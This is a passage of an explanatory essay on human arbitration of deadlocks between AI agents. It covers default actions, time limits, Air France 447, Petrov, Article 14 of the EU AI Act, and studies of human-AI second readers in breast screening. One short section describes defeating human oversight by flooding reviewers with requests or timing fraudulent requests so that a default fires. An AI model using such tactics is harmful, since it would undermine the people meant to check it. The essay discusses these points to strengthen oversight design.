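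Researchers have not settled how much of this is due to frequency. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (November 2026) still lists it as a hypothesis that developers review requests less closely when they receive more of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited and argues that a system that asks 500 times a day can be less safe than one that asks five times. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with that argument, but it did not compare people who received many requests with people who received few.

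An arbiter with the equivalent habit would side with the same agent at every deadlock, though none of these studies tested this. If a manager does that, a fixed ranking of the agents would give the department the same decisions without the delay.

### Choosing a time limit and a default action

Claude Code stops by default after the classifier has blocked three steps in a row, or 20 in one session. It then prompts the user, or ends the process if there is no user to prompt.

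To choose a default, the department can compare what each action would cost if it turned out to be wrong. Suppose one letter in 20 announcing a new bank account is forged. Paying without an answer then loses €40,000 on each forged letter, an average of €2,000 per letter. Holding the payment until the next day costs, say, a €50 late fee on each genuine letter, an average of €47.50 per letter. The default should be "hold" unless fewer than about one letter in 800 is forged.

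Doing nothing can also be the more harmful choice. If paying late would stop a production line that earns €10,000 a day, holding the payment for a day would cost more than the €2,000 expected loss from paying. The department should then arrange for a second person to answer, because a two-minute telephone call would avoid both losses. Over Überlingen, waiting was not safe because both aircraft were flying level at almost the same height.

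Attackers can also exploit a default. If the software paid the invoice after four hours of silence, a fraudster could send the letter on a public holiday or flood the manager with other requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* lists such flooding as a known attack on human reviewers. An irreversible action is therefore a poor default, even when it gives better results on average.

The time limit depends on what another hour of waiting is worth. Let r be the probability that the arbiter answers within the next hour, G the average saving if the arbiter decides instead of the default, and w the harm done by an hour's delay. The system should keep waiting as long as

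r × G > w.

Suppose two agents disagree about which carrier should deliver a parcel, and the default is to book the cheaper one. The manager's answer would save €60 on average, but each hour of delay costs €5. If there is a 50% chance that the manager will reply in the next hour, waiting is worth €30, which is more than the delay costs, so the system should wait. If the manager still hasn't replied by evening, they have probably gone home. Once the chance of a reply in the next hour falls to 5%, waiting is worth only €3, so the system should book the cheaper carrier.

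A time limit that is long enough on a quiet day can be far too short on a busy one. If an arbiter handles six cases an hour in order of arrival, 0.2% of cases would still be undecided after two hours when three arrive an hour, 14% when five arrive, and 55% when 5.7 arrive. At 5.7 an hour, the default would decide more disputes than the arbiter, including some that needed a person. The department could prevent this by settling more of its minor disputes by rule, though an arbiter who sees too few cases may get out of practice.

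## What makes a person's decision at a deadlock a good one

If one in 20 letters giving a supplier's new bank account is forged, a manager who answers "pay" to every dispute over these letters, without reading anything, will be right 95% of the time. After ten disputes, there is a 60% chance that the company has lost nothing. A colleague who telephones every supplier might lose €40,000 in the first week because a fraudster has diverted one supplier's calls. If the department judged the two by their results so far, it would wrongly trust the manager who reads nothing over the one who checks.

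A decision at a deadlock is good if the arbiter reaches it in a way that is likely to produce the right answer, given what anyone could find out in the time available. Such a decision can still turn out badly. The department can check six conditions before it knows the outcome.

| Condition | What it means for the disputed invoice |
|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge | The arbiter knows how suppliers usually announce a new account |
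| Evidence the agents lacked | The arbiter calls the supplier on a number that did not come from the letter |
| Independent judgment | The arbiter forms a view of the letter before reading the agents' answers |
| Enough time | The request arrives early enough for a call before the payment run |
| Power to choose an option nobody proposed | The arbiter can pay into the old account or ask for a new invoice |
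| Stated reasons | The record shows who confirmed the account, when, and on which number |

New evidence matters most for the invoice, since a manager who only rereads the file may do worse than the agents' vote. But a buyer who has dealt with the supplier for ten years may recognise a forgery without calling anyone. Stated reasons mainly help whoever checks the decision later. They also make it harder to skip a step, because few managers will write "confirmed by telephone" if they have not telephoned.

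*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for a person overseeing an AI system: the power to affect what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Self-control and intention are harder to check than the conditions in the table. For example, a manager who has the means and time to make a call may still not make it because the working week is nearly over. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage good intentions, though designers may not be able to stop people with a conflict of interest.

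Two well-documented emergencies test these conditions, although neither involved AI agents that disagreed. On Air France flight 447, speed measurements within one automated system conflicted, and in 1983 a Soviet officer doubted a computer's warning.

### Air France 447

The Airbus A330 has three systems that measure airspeed, and its flight control computers settle small differences by rule. Normally they use the middle value. If one reading strays too far from the other two, they discard it and use the average of the others. If those two also differ too much, the computers discard both and switch to a mode in which the pilot can stall the aircraft, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

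On 1 June 2009, an A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard when ice crystals probably blocked its speed probes. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly the plane by hand while the captain was resting. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

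The procedure for doubtful airspeed told pilots to rely on the angle of the nose and the engine thrust, so the copilots did not have to work out which speed was right. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two, and the speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. But the copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

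The copilots had full control of the aircraft, so they could choose any option. The other conditions held only in part or not at all. Both had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous year, but neither at high altitude. No display clearly showed the angle at which the wings met the air, or that the computers had found the measured speeds inconsistent. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. It started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

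The pilot's judgment was probably not independent either. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared and then returned with an instruction to raise the nose. The BEA thinks the pilot probably followed this instruction, although the procedure recommends switching the flight director off.

Time was short but might have been enough for a prepared crew. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The copilots did not tell each other what they were trying to do. When the captain returned after about a minute and a half, they told him that they had tried everything, which gave him little information to act on.

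Crews on earlier flights had also repeatedly failed to apply the procedure when they lost their speed readings, and according to the BEA, the industry's reporting systems did not reveal this. An airline that looks only at outcomes has little reason to investigate a bad decision after a safe landing.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning base near Moscow. The computers reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov's instructions were to base his decision on the computers, but he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, as he recalled 30 years later in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. He was right. According to Russia Matters, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles.

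Petrov had relevant knowledge. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also doubted the new satellite system and found it suspicious that the alert had passed almost 30 levels of checks so easily. His judgment was independent, since he rejected the computers' answer.

His extra evidence was weaker than it may seem. Radar operators told him they saw no missiles, but ground radar would have detected missiles some minutes after the satellites did. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that he decided less than five minutes after the alert began. At that point, the radar screen might have been clear even during a real attack.

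Petrov had no fixed time limit, but every second of delay would have mattered in an attack. He overruled the computers, which his instructions did not allow. He also made mistakes in the logbook that night and received a reprimand for them a few days later.

Petrov's decision would probably still have been good if the missiles had been real. He told the BBC that he was never certain and put the odds at 50-50, so the choice depended on how bad each mistake would have been. If he had dismissed a real attack, Soviet leaders would have lost several minutes of warning, though radar might still have alerted them, and the missiles would have landed whatever he reported. Confirming a false alarm seems much worse, because the leaders might have started a nuclear war over a reflection.

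A Soviet general might have objected that nuclear deterrence depends on officers reporting what the computers show, and that Petrov had no right to weigh the consequences. That objection is about his authority rather than his reasoning, and it would apply whether or not the missiles were real.

His report to headquarters is harder to defend, because he announced a malfunction when he thought the odds were even. An arbiter should normally pass on such doubts. A finance manager who writes "probably genuine, but I could not reach the supplier" lets the department wait a day. In 1983, however, an uncertain report might have led somebody to launch.

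### Who is entitled to decide

When a deadlock is over a fact, such as whether the missiles existed or whether the supplier sent the letter, the arbiter should be judged on accuracy. Some deadlocks remain even after everyone agrees on the facts, because any decision will go against somebody's interests.

For example, a company has €50,000 left in its maintenance budget. Ana runs the warehouse, and her agent requests €40,000 to repair the roof. Ben runs the packing hall, where summers are hot, and his agent requests €30,000 for air conditioning. A surveyor can estimate whether the roof will last another winter, and a thermometer can show how hot the hall gets. But these facts don't determine how much damage to its stock the company should risk to make its packers more comfortable.

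The company therefore has to establish who has the authority to decide before it considers who would decide well. The finance manager knows what the company can afford but may have no authority over working conditions. Ana may understand buildings better than anyone, but she has a stake in the outcome. If the operations director is responsible for both the roof and the hall, the director should decide, even if someone else is better at estimating costs.

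The same question arises when people leave the decision to an AI system. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent serving several users needs an explicit rule for conflicts, because without one it may favour whoever writes more assertively. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes a rule under which the agent tries to satisfy the users as far as possible but gives more weight to those with more authority in the organisation. If Ana's rank gave her three times Ben's weight, she would get the roof unless Ben valued the air conditioning more than three times as much as she valued the roof. This rule is predictable, but higher rank doesn't necessarily bring authority over this budget. The rule would also let Ana's seniority count in her own dispute.

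The arbiter should also hear from Ben himself, because his agent is an advocate. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent should protect its user's private information and hold the user's stated position under pressure. Ben may know that €10,000 worth of fans would be enough for this summer, and a loyal agent might keep that to itself. If the director asks Ben directly, the company can repair the roof and buy the fans for exactly €50,000, which neither agent proposed. The packers are also affected, and no agent represents them.

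Nobody can score the director's choice against a correct answer. The company can still check whether the director had authority over the budget and no personal stake in it, whether Ana, Ben and the packers had a chance to speak, and whether the written reasons answer the losing side's strongest point. It can also check whether the director would have applied the same principle if the names had been swapped.

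### Responsibility without control

An arbiter can have the authority to decide but lack the means to decide well. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame after an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

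One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed it held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Early news reports still focused on human error.

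Elish argues that the pilots of Air France 447 were in a similar position. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it disconnects and the crew then loses control, the failure is officially the crew's alone. Software that escalates deadlocks could meet a similar standard by delivering each request to a manager's inbox, even if the manager has no way to answer well.

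Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that these accidents became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

Elish's article is about public opinion, mainly in the United States, and doesn't examine legal liability, which can also shift later. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. A lower court had cleared both companies in 2023, and both now said they would appeal to France's highest court, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus,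 Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had emphasised poor training and a failure to act on earlier problems with the probes, whereas the BEA's report had focused mainly on what the pilots did.

The six conditions help assign responsibility for a lost €40,000 more fairly. If the manager had a safe number to call and an hour to spare but approved the payment without reading the request, the manager is largely to blame. If the request arrived four minutes before the payment run and contained only two confidently worded paragraphs, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the escalation.

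### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act will oblige companies to give some overseers part of what they need. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rule on human oversight, which covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

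- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The rule does not apply yet. Under an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, it will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). The 2027 date covers uses including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Software that only checks suppliers' invoices is probably outside the high-risk class.

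Even where it applies, Article 14 would not guarantee a good decision at a deadlock. It covers knowledge of the system and the risk of copying its output, but not evidence from outside the system or time to collect it. The right to override an output also helps less when two agents produce incompatible outputs. The overseer can reject both, but the article doesn't require the system to offer a third option. It doesn't require written reasons either. Record keeping is a separate requirement of the Act, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes.

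Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

### Measuring an arbiter

A department can test how well its arbiters decide by planting cases to which it already knows the answer. It might mix invoices from past frauds into a manager's requests and have the software block any payment on them. A manager who gets 17 of 20 planted cases right scores 85%, but their true accuracy could be from about 62% to 97%. Planting many more forgeries than the manager would normally see may also make the manager more alert, which would inflate the score.

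Later outcomes are easier to collect. A manager who holds back a genuine payment soon hears from the supplier, and one who pays a fraudster soon hears from the real supplier, who is still waiting for the money. Other decisions leave no outcome to check. If a manager refuses to let an agent order from a new supplier, nobody finds out whether that supplier would have been reliable.

A few outcomes are weak evidence of how well a person decides. Suppose one manager checks by telephone and is right on 95% of deadlocks, while another only rereads the file and is right on 70%. If the department doesn't know which of the two it is watching, one correct decision favours the careful manager by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.70), while ten in a row favour that manager by about 21 to 1. The department should also count wrong payments separately from wrong holds, because wrong payments cost far more.

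The department can also give the case to a second arbiter who has not seen the first decision. But a high rate of agreement can be misleading. If two managers each answer "pay" to a random 90% of requests, they will agree on 82% of them. They may also agree because both trusted the same wrong telephone number.

If the second manager gets only the original request, comparing the two decisions shows whether both managers would have looked for the same evidence. If the file also includes a note of the first manager's call to the supplier, the comparison shows whether they draw the same conclusion from it. For Ana and Ben's budget, a second director's answer can't show that the first was wrong. But if the two directors often disagree, the outcome depends on who was on duty, and the company needs a clearer policy.

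### When one ruling should settle later cases

Some decisions can prevent the same deadlock from recurring. If a manager decides that two scratched chairs in 400 do not make a delivery incomplete, the agents can apply that decision to later deliveries, because it interprets a department rule that covers those deliveries too. The agents cannot use a decision that one letter is genuine to judge the next letter. They can reuse the account number that the supplier confirmed by telephone, though, and should not have to ask about it again until it changes.

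A mistake in a binding ruling also affects every case the ruling settles. Suppose a manager interprets the payment rule as the company intended 90% of the time. If the manager decides 50 similar invoices separately, and the mistakes are independent, about five will be wrong. If one ruling settles all 50, the average is still five, but there is a 10% chance that all 50 are wrong. At €40 per request, making one request instead of 50 saves €1,960. The department can spend some of that on making the ruling more reliable, for example by asking a second manager to judge the question independently.

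A person who makes a binding ruling needs authority over later cases as well as the present one. The clerk on duty may be entitled to release one payment but not to decide how the company treats every scratched delivery. The person must also explain which facts mattered. Agents can't apply "accept the chairs" to a delivery of tables, but they can apply "accept minor damage to less than 1% of the items, and ask for a discount." The operations director's choice of the roof over air conditioning should not bind next year's budget, because by then the roof will be sound and the hall will be just as hot. A principle behind that choice, such as dealing with urgent damage before improvements, could reasonably last until somebody with the same authority changes it.

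Someone may exploit a ruling that tells agents to go ahead, so it needs more caution than one that tells them to stop. If the agents must accept any letter on a supplier's usual letterhead, a fraudster only has to copy the letterhead. Petrov's decision would have been a dangerous precedent for the same reason. If Soviet officers had dismissed every alert of five missiles or fewer, an enemy who learned the rule could have attacked with five. After the false alarm, programmers rewrote the warning software to filter out reflections better.

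## How accurately people resolve disagreements

The best evidence on how often people settle a disagreement correctly comes from studies of disputes between a human and an AI, not between AI agents. Most of these studies use questions with a known answer, such as whether a mole is cancerous or a video is fake, so researchers can count the mistakes.

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they differ, a second person decides the case. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) derive the accuracy of this procedure in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, using p for the probability that a person is right and q for the probability that the AI is right. If all errors are independent, the tree can reach the right answer in three ways.

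| First person | AI | Second person | Probability | If p = 75% and q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not needed | pq | 60% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | p(1 − q)p | 11.25% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | (1 − p)qp | 15% |

The tree's accuracy is pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp, which here is 86.25%, better than either a person or the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 35% of cases, so the tree needs 1.35 people per case on average. A majority vote among three such people would be right 84.4% of the time. It would need about 2.4 people per case, even if the third voted only when the first two disagreed.

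The tree can also be much worse than the AI alone. If people are right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, the tree's accuracy is

0.51 × 0.87 + 0.51 × 0.13 × 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.87 × 0.51 ≈ 69.5%.

The first person and the AI then disagree in 49% of cases. The AI is right in about 87% of these disputes, but the second person settles them almost at random.

The second person improves on the AI only if they are right about disputes more often than the AI is, which is the comparison of h with m in the escalation test. If errors are independent, this happens when the AI's accuracy, q, is below p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is each person's accuracy. That limit is 90% if people are right 75% of the time, but 52% if they are right 51% of the time.

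People also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the tree less accurate. Suppose the second person repeats the first person's answer, right or wrong, in 40% of cases and judges independently in the rest. In the 75% and 80% example, accuracy falls from 86.25% to 81.75%. If the second person repeats the answer in more than about 56% of cases, the tree is less accurate than the AI alone.

Berger and colleagues tried the tree on six existing datasets about skin cancer, fake videos, criminal rearrest and world events. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six datasets. The researchers defend the tree partly because at least one person approves every final answer and can be held accountable for it.

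### Why advised people did worse than second judges

Companies more often show the AI's answer to one person, who makes the final decision. The same group compared this arrangement with the tree on ten datasets, which contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall, although in four of them the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. The tree needed a second person in 20% of cases when experts examined colonoscopy videos, 22% for book reviews, and 49% when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews.

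In these studies, the researchers used software to pair answers that people had already given without any help from an AI. The "second judges" answered the original question without knowing that anyone had disagreed about it, so nobody was settling a dispute.

The two arrangements differ only when the first person and the AI disagree. When the AI was right, second judges sided with it in 71% of disputes, while advised people switched to its answer in 34%. When the AI was wrong, second judges rejected its answer in 47% of disputes, and advised people rejected it in 80%.

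Advised people mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. This protected them from bad advice but also led them to reject much of the good advice. Second judges had no earlier answer to defend, but their 47% suggests that the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people. If their errors had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right equally often in both kinds of dispute.

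The next table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which the first person is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%. Of every 100 cases, both are right in 60, only the AI in 20, and only the person in 15.

| Who settles the dispute | Follows the AI when it is right | Rejects the AI when it is wrong | Accuracy over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the AI's answer always stands | 100% | 0% | 80% |
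| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% | 78.8% |
| A second judge, at the measured rates | 71% | 47% | 81.25% |
| A second judge with independent errors | 75% | 75% | 86.25% |

At the measured rates, most of the improvement that the formula predicted disappears. The real datasets are even less favourable, because the AI was right in more of the disputes. Of every 100 cases, about 34 were disputes. The AI was right in about 21 of them and the first person in 13. Second judges would settle about 21 of the 34 correctly, and advised people would settle 17 or 18. Always accepting the AI's answer would also settle 21 correctly, without a second person.

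These averages combine tasks with very different results. When ChatGPT 3.5 checked news headlines, it was right only 52% of the time, counting "unsure" as wrong. Always siding with it would have been a poor rule. With the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, as in the second calculation above. People who saw the AI's answer and learned how accurate it was beat the tree by 6 points, probably because they followed the AI more often.

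The second judge's ability also matters. In five of the datasets, the researchers could divide people into three groups by how well they did without AI. With a second judge from the best group, the tree beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's ability. With one from the weakest group, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. An accounts department with one excellent fraud specialist should have that person settle disputes instead of making the initial checks.

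### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening offers evidence from people who knew they were settling a disagreement. In the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Arbiters review only the disagreements at some centres and every proposed recall at others.

Warren, Venton and colleagues tested what would happen if an AI made by Google replaced the second specialist (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, *Nature Cancer*, March 2026). They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. The earlier opinions came from two specialists in 3,449 cases and from one specialist and the AI in the other 5,283.

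| | Two specialists | One specialist and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of women with cancer whom arbiters or readers would recall | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom they would not recall | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Cases needing arbitration at centre 1 (disagreements only) | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Cases needing arbitration at centre 2 (all proposed recalls) | 11.3% | 13.8% |

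Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, including many that nobody had noticed at the time. The final results with the AI met the study's test of being no more than 5 percentage points worse, and the small gain in sensitivity could be due to chance. Assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, the AI cut total reading time by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, despite the extra disputes.

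The arbiters overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases (74%) where it had flagged a woman without cancer. They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer by the study's definition, so they removed about 25 false alarms for every cancer they dismissed. A missed cancer is the more serious mistake, because it may have three more years to grow, whereas an unnecessary recall means another appointment and some anxious days.

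A single accuracy figure would be misleading because 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases involved no cancer. An arbiter who never recalled anyone would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed every cancer.

Arbitration also removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Some cancers cause symptoms between screening rounds, after a mammogram that appeared normal. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged 32.4% of these cancers when the AI took part, compared with 15.4% when two specialists read the mammograms. After arbitration, those shares fell to 8.8% and 5.9%.

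Some of the 93 decisions were reasonable. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked it correctly. An arbiter who examined the marked area and found nothing suspicious had good grounds to reject the AI's answer, even though the woman did have cancer. In 24 other cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, so the arbiters had the right evidence.

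Unlike the AI, the arbiters could also compare a mammogram with an earlier one, which may sometimes have misled them. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with about half of all the women in disputes involving the AI. In about two thirds of the overruled cases with earlier images, arbiters reported that the images had changed their decision. Warren and colleagues suggest that seeing no change may have reassured them.

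The study has some limits as a test of arbitration. The decisions did not affect any woman's care, only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and Google employed some of the researchers. The arbiters looked at the mammograms before they saw the earlier opinions, but could see those opinions when they decided.

In a live trial, radiologists seemed even more reluctant to act on an AI's opinion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports results from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women. In consensus discussions, radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI.

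This looks like unjustified distrust of the AI, but the figures don't prove it. If the radiologists recalled only the most alarming of the cases the AI flagged, many of the recalled women would have cancer even if none of the others did. The later health of the women they didn't recall will show whether they should have recalled more.

In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI to the usual two readers for 15,356 women. The consensus panel had to discuss 2,264 cases instead of 1,403. It recalled 838 women instead of 689 and found ten more cancers, or one for every 86 extra discussions. The study can't show how many cancers the panel wrongly dismissed, because it counted women as cancer-free if the panel recommended no further tests.

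### Knowing that the first reader was an AI

An arbiter may be more critical of an answer after learning who gave it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A radiologist or a commercial AI marked suspicious areas, and four other radiologists then each made their own final decision about every woman. Software chose at random whether the marks came from a human or the AI and whether the radiologist making the decision knew which. The marks looked the same either way.

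Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had read first, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. This comparison combines human and AI first readers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that an AI had read first. Overall, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors in the readings of individual breasts, but they turned 68 correct readings into wrong ones.

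People were better at correcting the AI than at correcting their colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had read first. Most of this advantage came from people removing the AI's false alarms.

Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the AI alone was right only 74.0% of the time and the radiologists 84.5%. Second readers improved on the AI's accuracy by almost 7 points and on their colleagues' by half a point, partly because the AI had made more errors for them to find.

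They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and all 13 marks came from the AI. The second reader knew the mark was the AI's in only seven of these cases, so distrust of AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The cancers were mostly small or subtle, and the AI's many false alarms may have distracted the readers.

These readers had no earlier mammograms to consult, and cancer was far more common than in ordinary screening, which may have made them more alert. One of the researchers worked for the AI's manufacturer. The comparison between readers who knew the source and those who didn't is more reliable than the correction rates.

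### Limits on combining human and AI answers

An arbiter never sees the errors that a person and an AI share, because the two agree in those cases, as two agents would. If the person is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, a perfect arbiter could achieve 95% accuracy when their errors are independent, but only 88% when the errors have a correlation of 0.4.

Correlated errors also make it harder for an arbiter to improve on the AI. Disputes fall from 35% of cases to 21%, and the AI is right in 62% of disputes instead of 57%. An arbiter who is right in about 60% of disputes would therefore be more accurate than the AI if errors were independent, but less accurate at the higher correlation.

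Rules that combine two answers without adding new evidence face a stricter limit. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) models a person and an AI that each give an answer and a confidence level, so a rule can follow whichever answer has stronger support. In this model, no such rule outperforms the better of the two if the correlation between their errors exceeds a certain threshold. When the correlation is high, both are close to guessing in most of their disputes, so their confidence gives little indication of who is right.

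Guo and colleagues tested this on 4,000 pairs, each with one person and one AI image classifier. Below the threshold, combining the answers improved accuracy by 4.2% on average. Above it, the average gain was 0.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Gains were larger when one party's confidence was a much better guide to its accuracy than the other's. An AI that is less accurate overall can therefore be useful if it is confident only when it is right.

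The threshold is hard to use in practice. The simple formula for it is exact only when both parties are right about half the time. For a person and an AI that are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation cannot exceed 1. A department would need records of the errors its own people and agents make to find out whether combining their answers helps.

The model also doesn't cover people who develop a new answer through discussion, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Its limit doesn't apply to a manager who calls the supplier either, because the call provides information that neither answer contained. But the limit may apply in full if the manager can see only the agents' answers and confidence scores.

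### What changes when the disagreement is between agents

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person judges every case, so a wrong answer can become final only if at least one person gave it. With two AI agents, people might not review the cases on which the agents agree.

How much an arbiter improves accuracy depends on how similar the agents' errors are. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time and an arbiter is right about 75% of the time when they disagree. If the agents' errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and they disagree 32% of the time, so overall accuracy is 64% + 32% × 0.75 = 88%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they disagree only 19.2% of the time, which gives the arbiter fewer chances to correct errors, and overall accuracy is 70.4% + 19.2% × 0.75 = 84.8%.

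A person can more easily help when two equally accurate agents disagree, because always siding with the same agent would settle only half of their disputes correctly. An arbiter who is right 62% of the time would improve on that. The second judges in the ten datasets were right about that often, but always siding with the AI would have done equally well there. The same arbiter would do harm by overruling the majority of three equally accurate agents whose errors are independent.

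Studies of one person and one AI can't show which of these situations a department is in. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that formal work on whether people and AI do better together has focused on such pairs. In larger systems, the result also depends on who takes part, in what order they judge, and how the system combines their answers. A manager may also see several conflicting AI opinions at once, and how they are displayed can affect the decision.

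The studies also say little about disputes without a correct answer, such as the one over Ana's roof and Ben's air conditioning.

Recalling a woman after breast screening is like calling the supplier about the disputed invoice, because both are ways to collect more evidence. When NHS arbiters overruled the AI on a woman with cancer, they also prevented the tests that could have shown they were wrong. A manager who rereads the letter, decides that it is genuine and doesn't call makes the same kind of mistake if the letter is forged. But the call takes two minutes and causes the supplier little trouble, so it takes much less suspicion to justify than recalling a woman for tests.

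## How the way a disagreement is presented changes the decision

The decision brief affects whether the manager picks up the phone. If it contains only the agents' answers and their confidence (94% for paying, 61% for holding), the manager has a reason to pay but no reason to call anyone. In most experiments on such displays, researchers show a person several AI opinions and measure what the person does with them, but the agents are not deadlocked.

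### Showing the votes

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each person made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each prediction, they answered alone, read each AI's answer and explanation, then made a final decision. The AIs were simple statistical models called decision trees, not agents, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Each AI was right on exactly 70% of cases, and people were right on about 64% without advice.

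People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on two of the tasks (73.7% against 70.6% for incomes, about 68% against 64% for dating). Having five advisers didn't reliably improve accuracy over having one. Giving the advisers faces, names and a chatty tone didn't change accuracy either.

How the votes were split made a bigger difference. The table shows how often people who first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

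| Advisers' votes | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5–0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People often followed the AIs even when all of them were wrong. If a person had predicted an income correctly and all three AIs disagreed with them, the person kept the right answer only 21% of the time. This rose to 60% if one of the three AIs agreed with the person. In the reoffending and dating tasks, a single dissenter among five AIs also reduced the majority's influence, but people's final answers were still more accurate than their first ones. After a 3–2 split, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones, and people were less confident in them.

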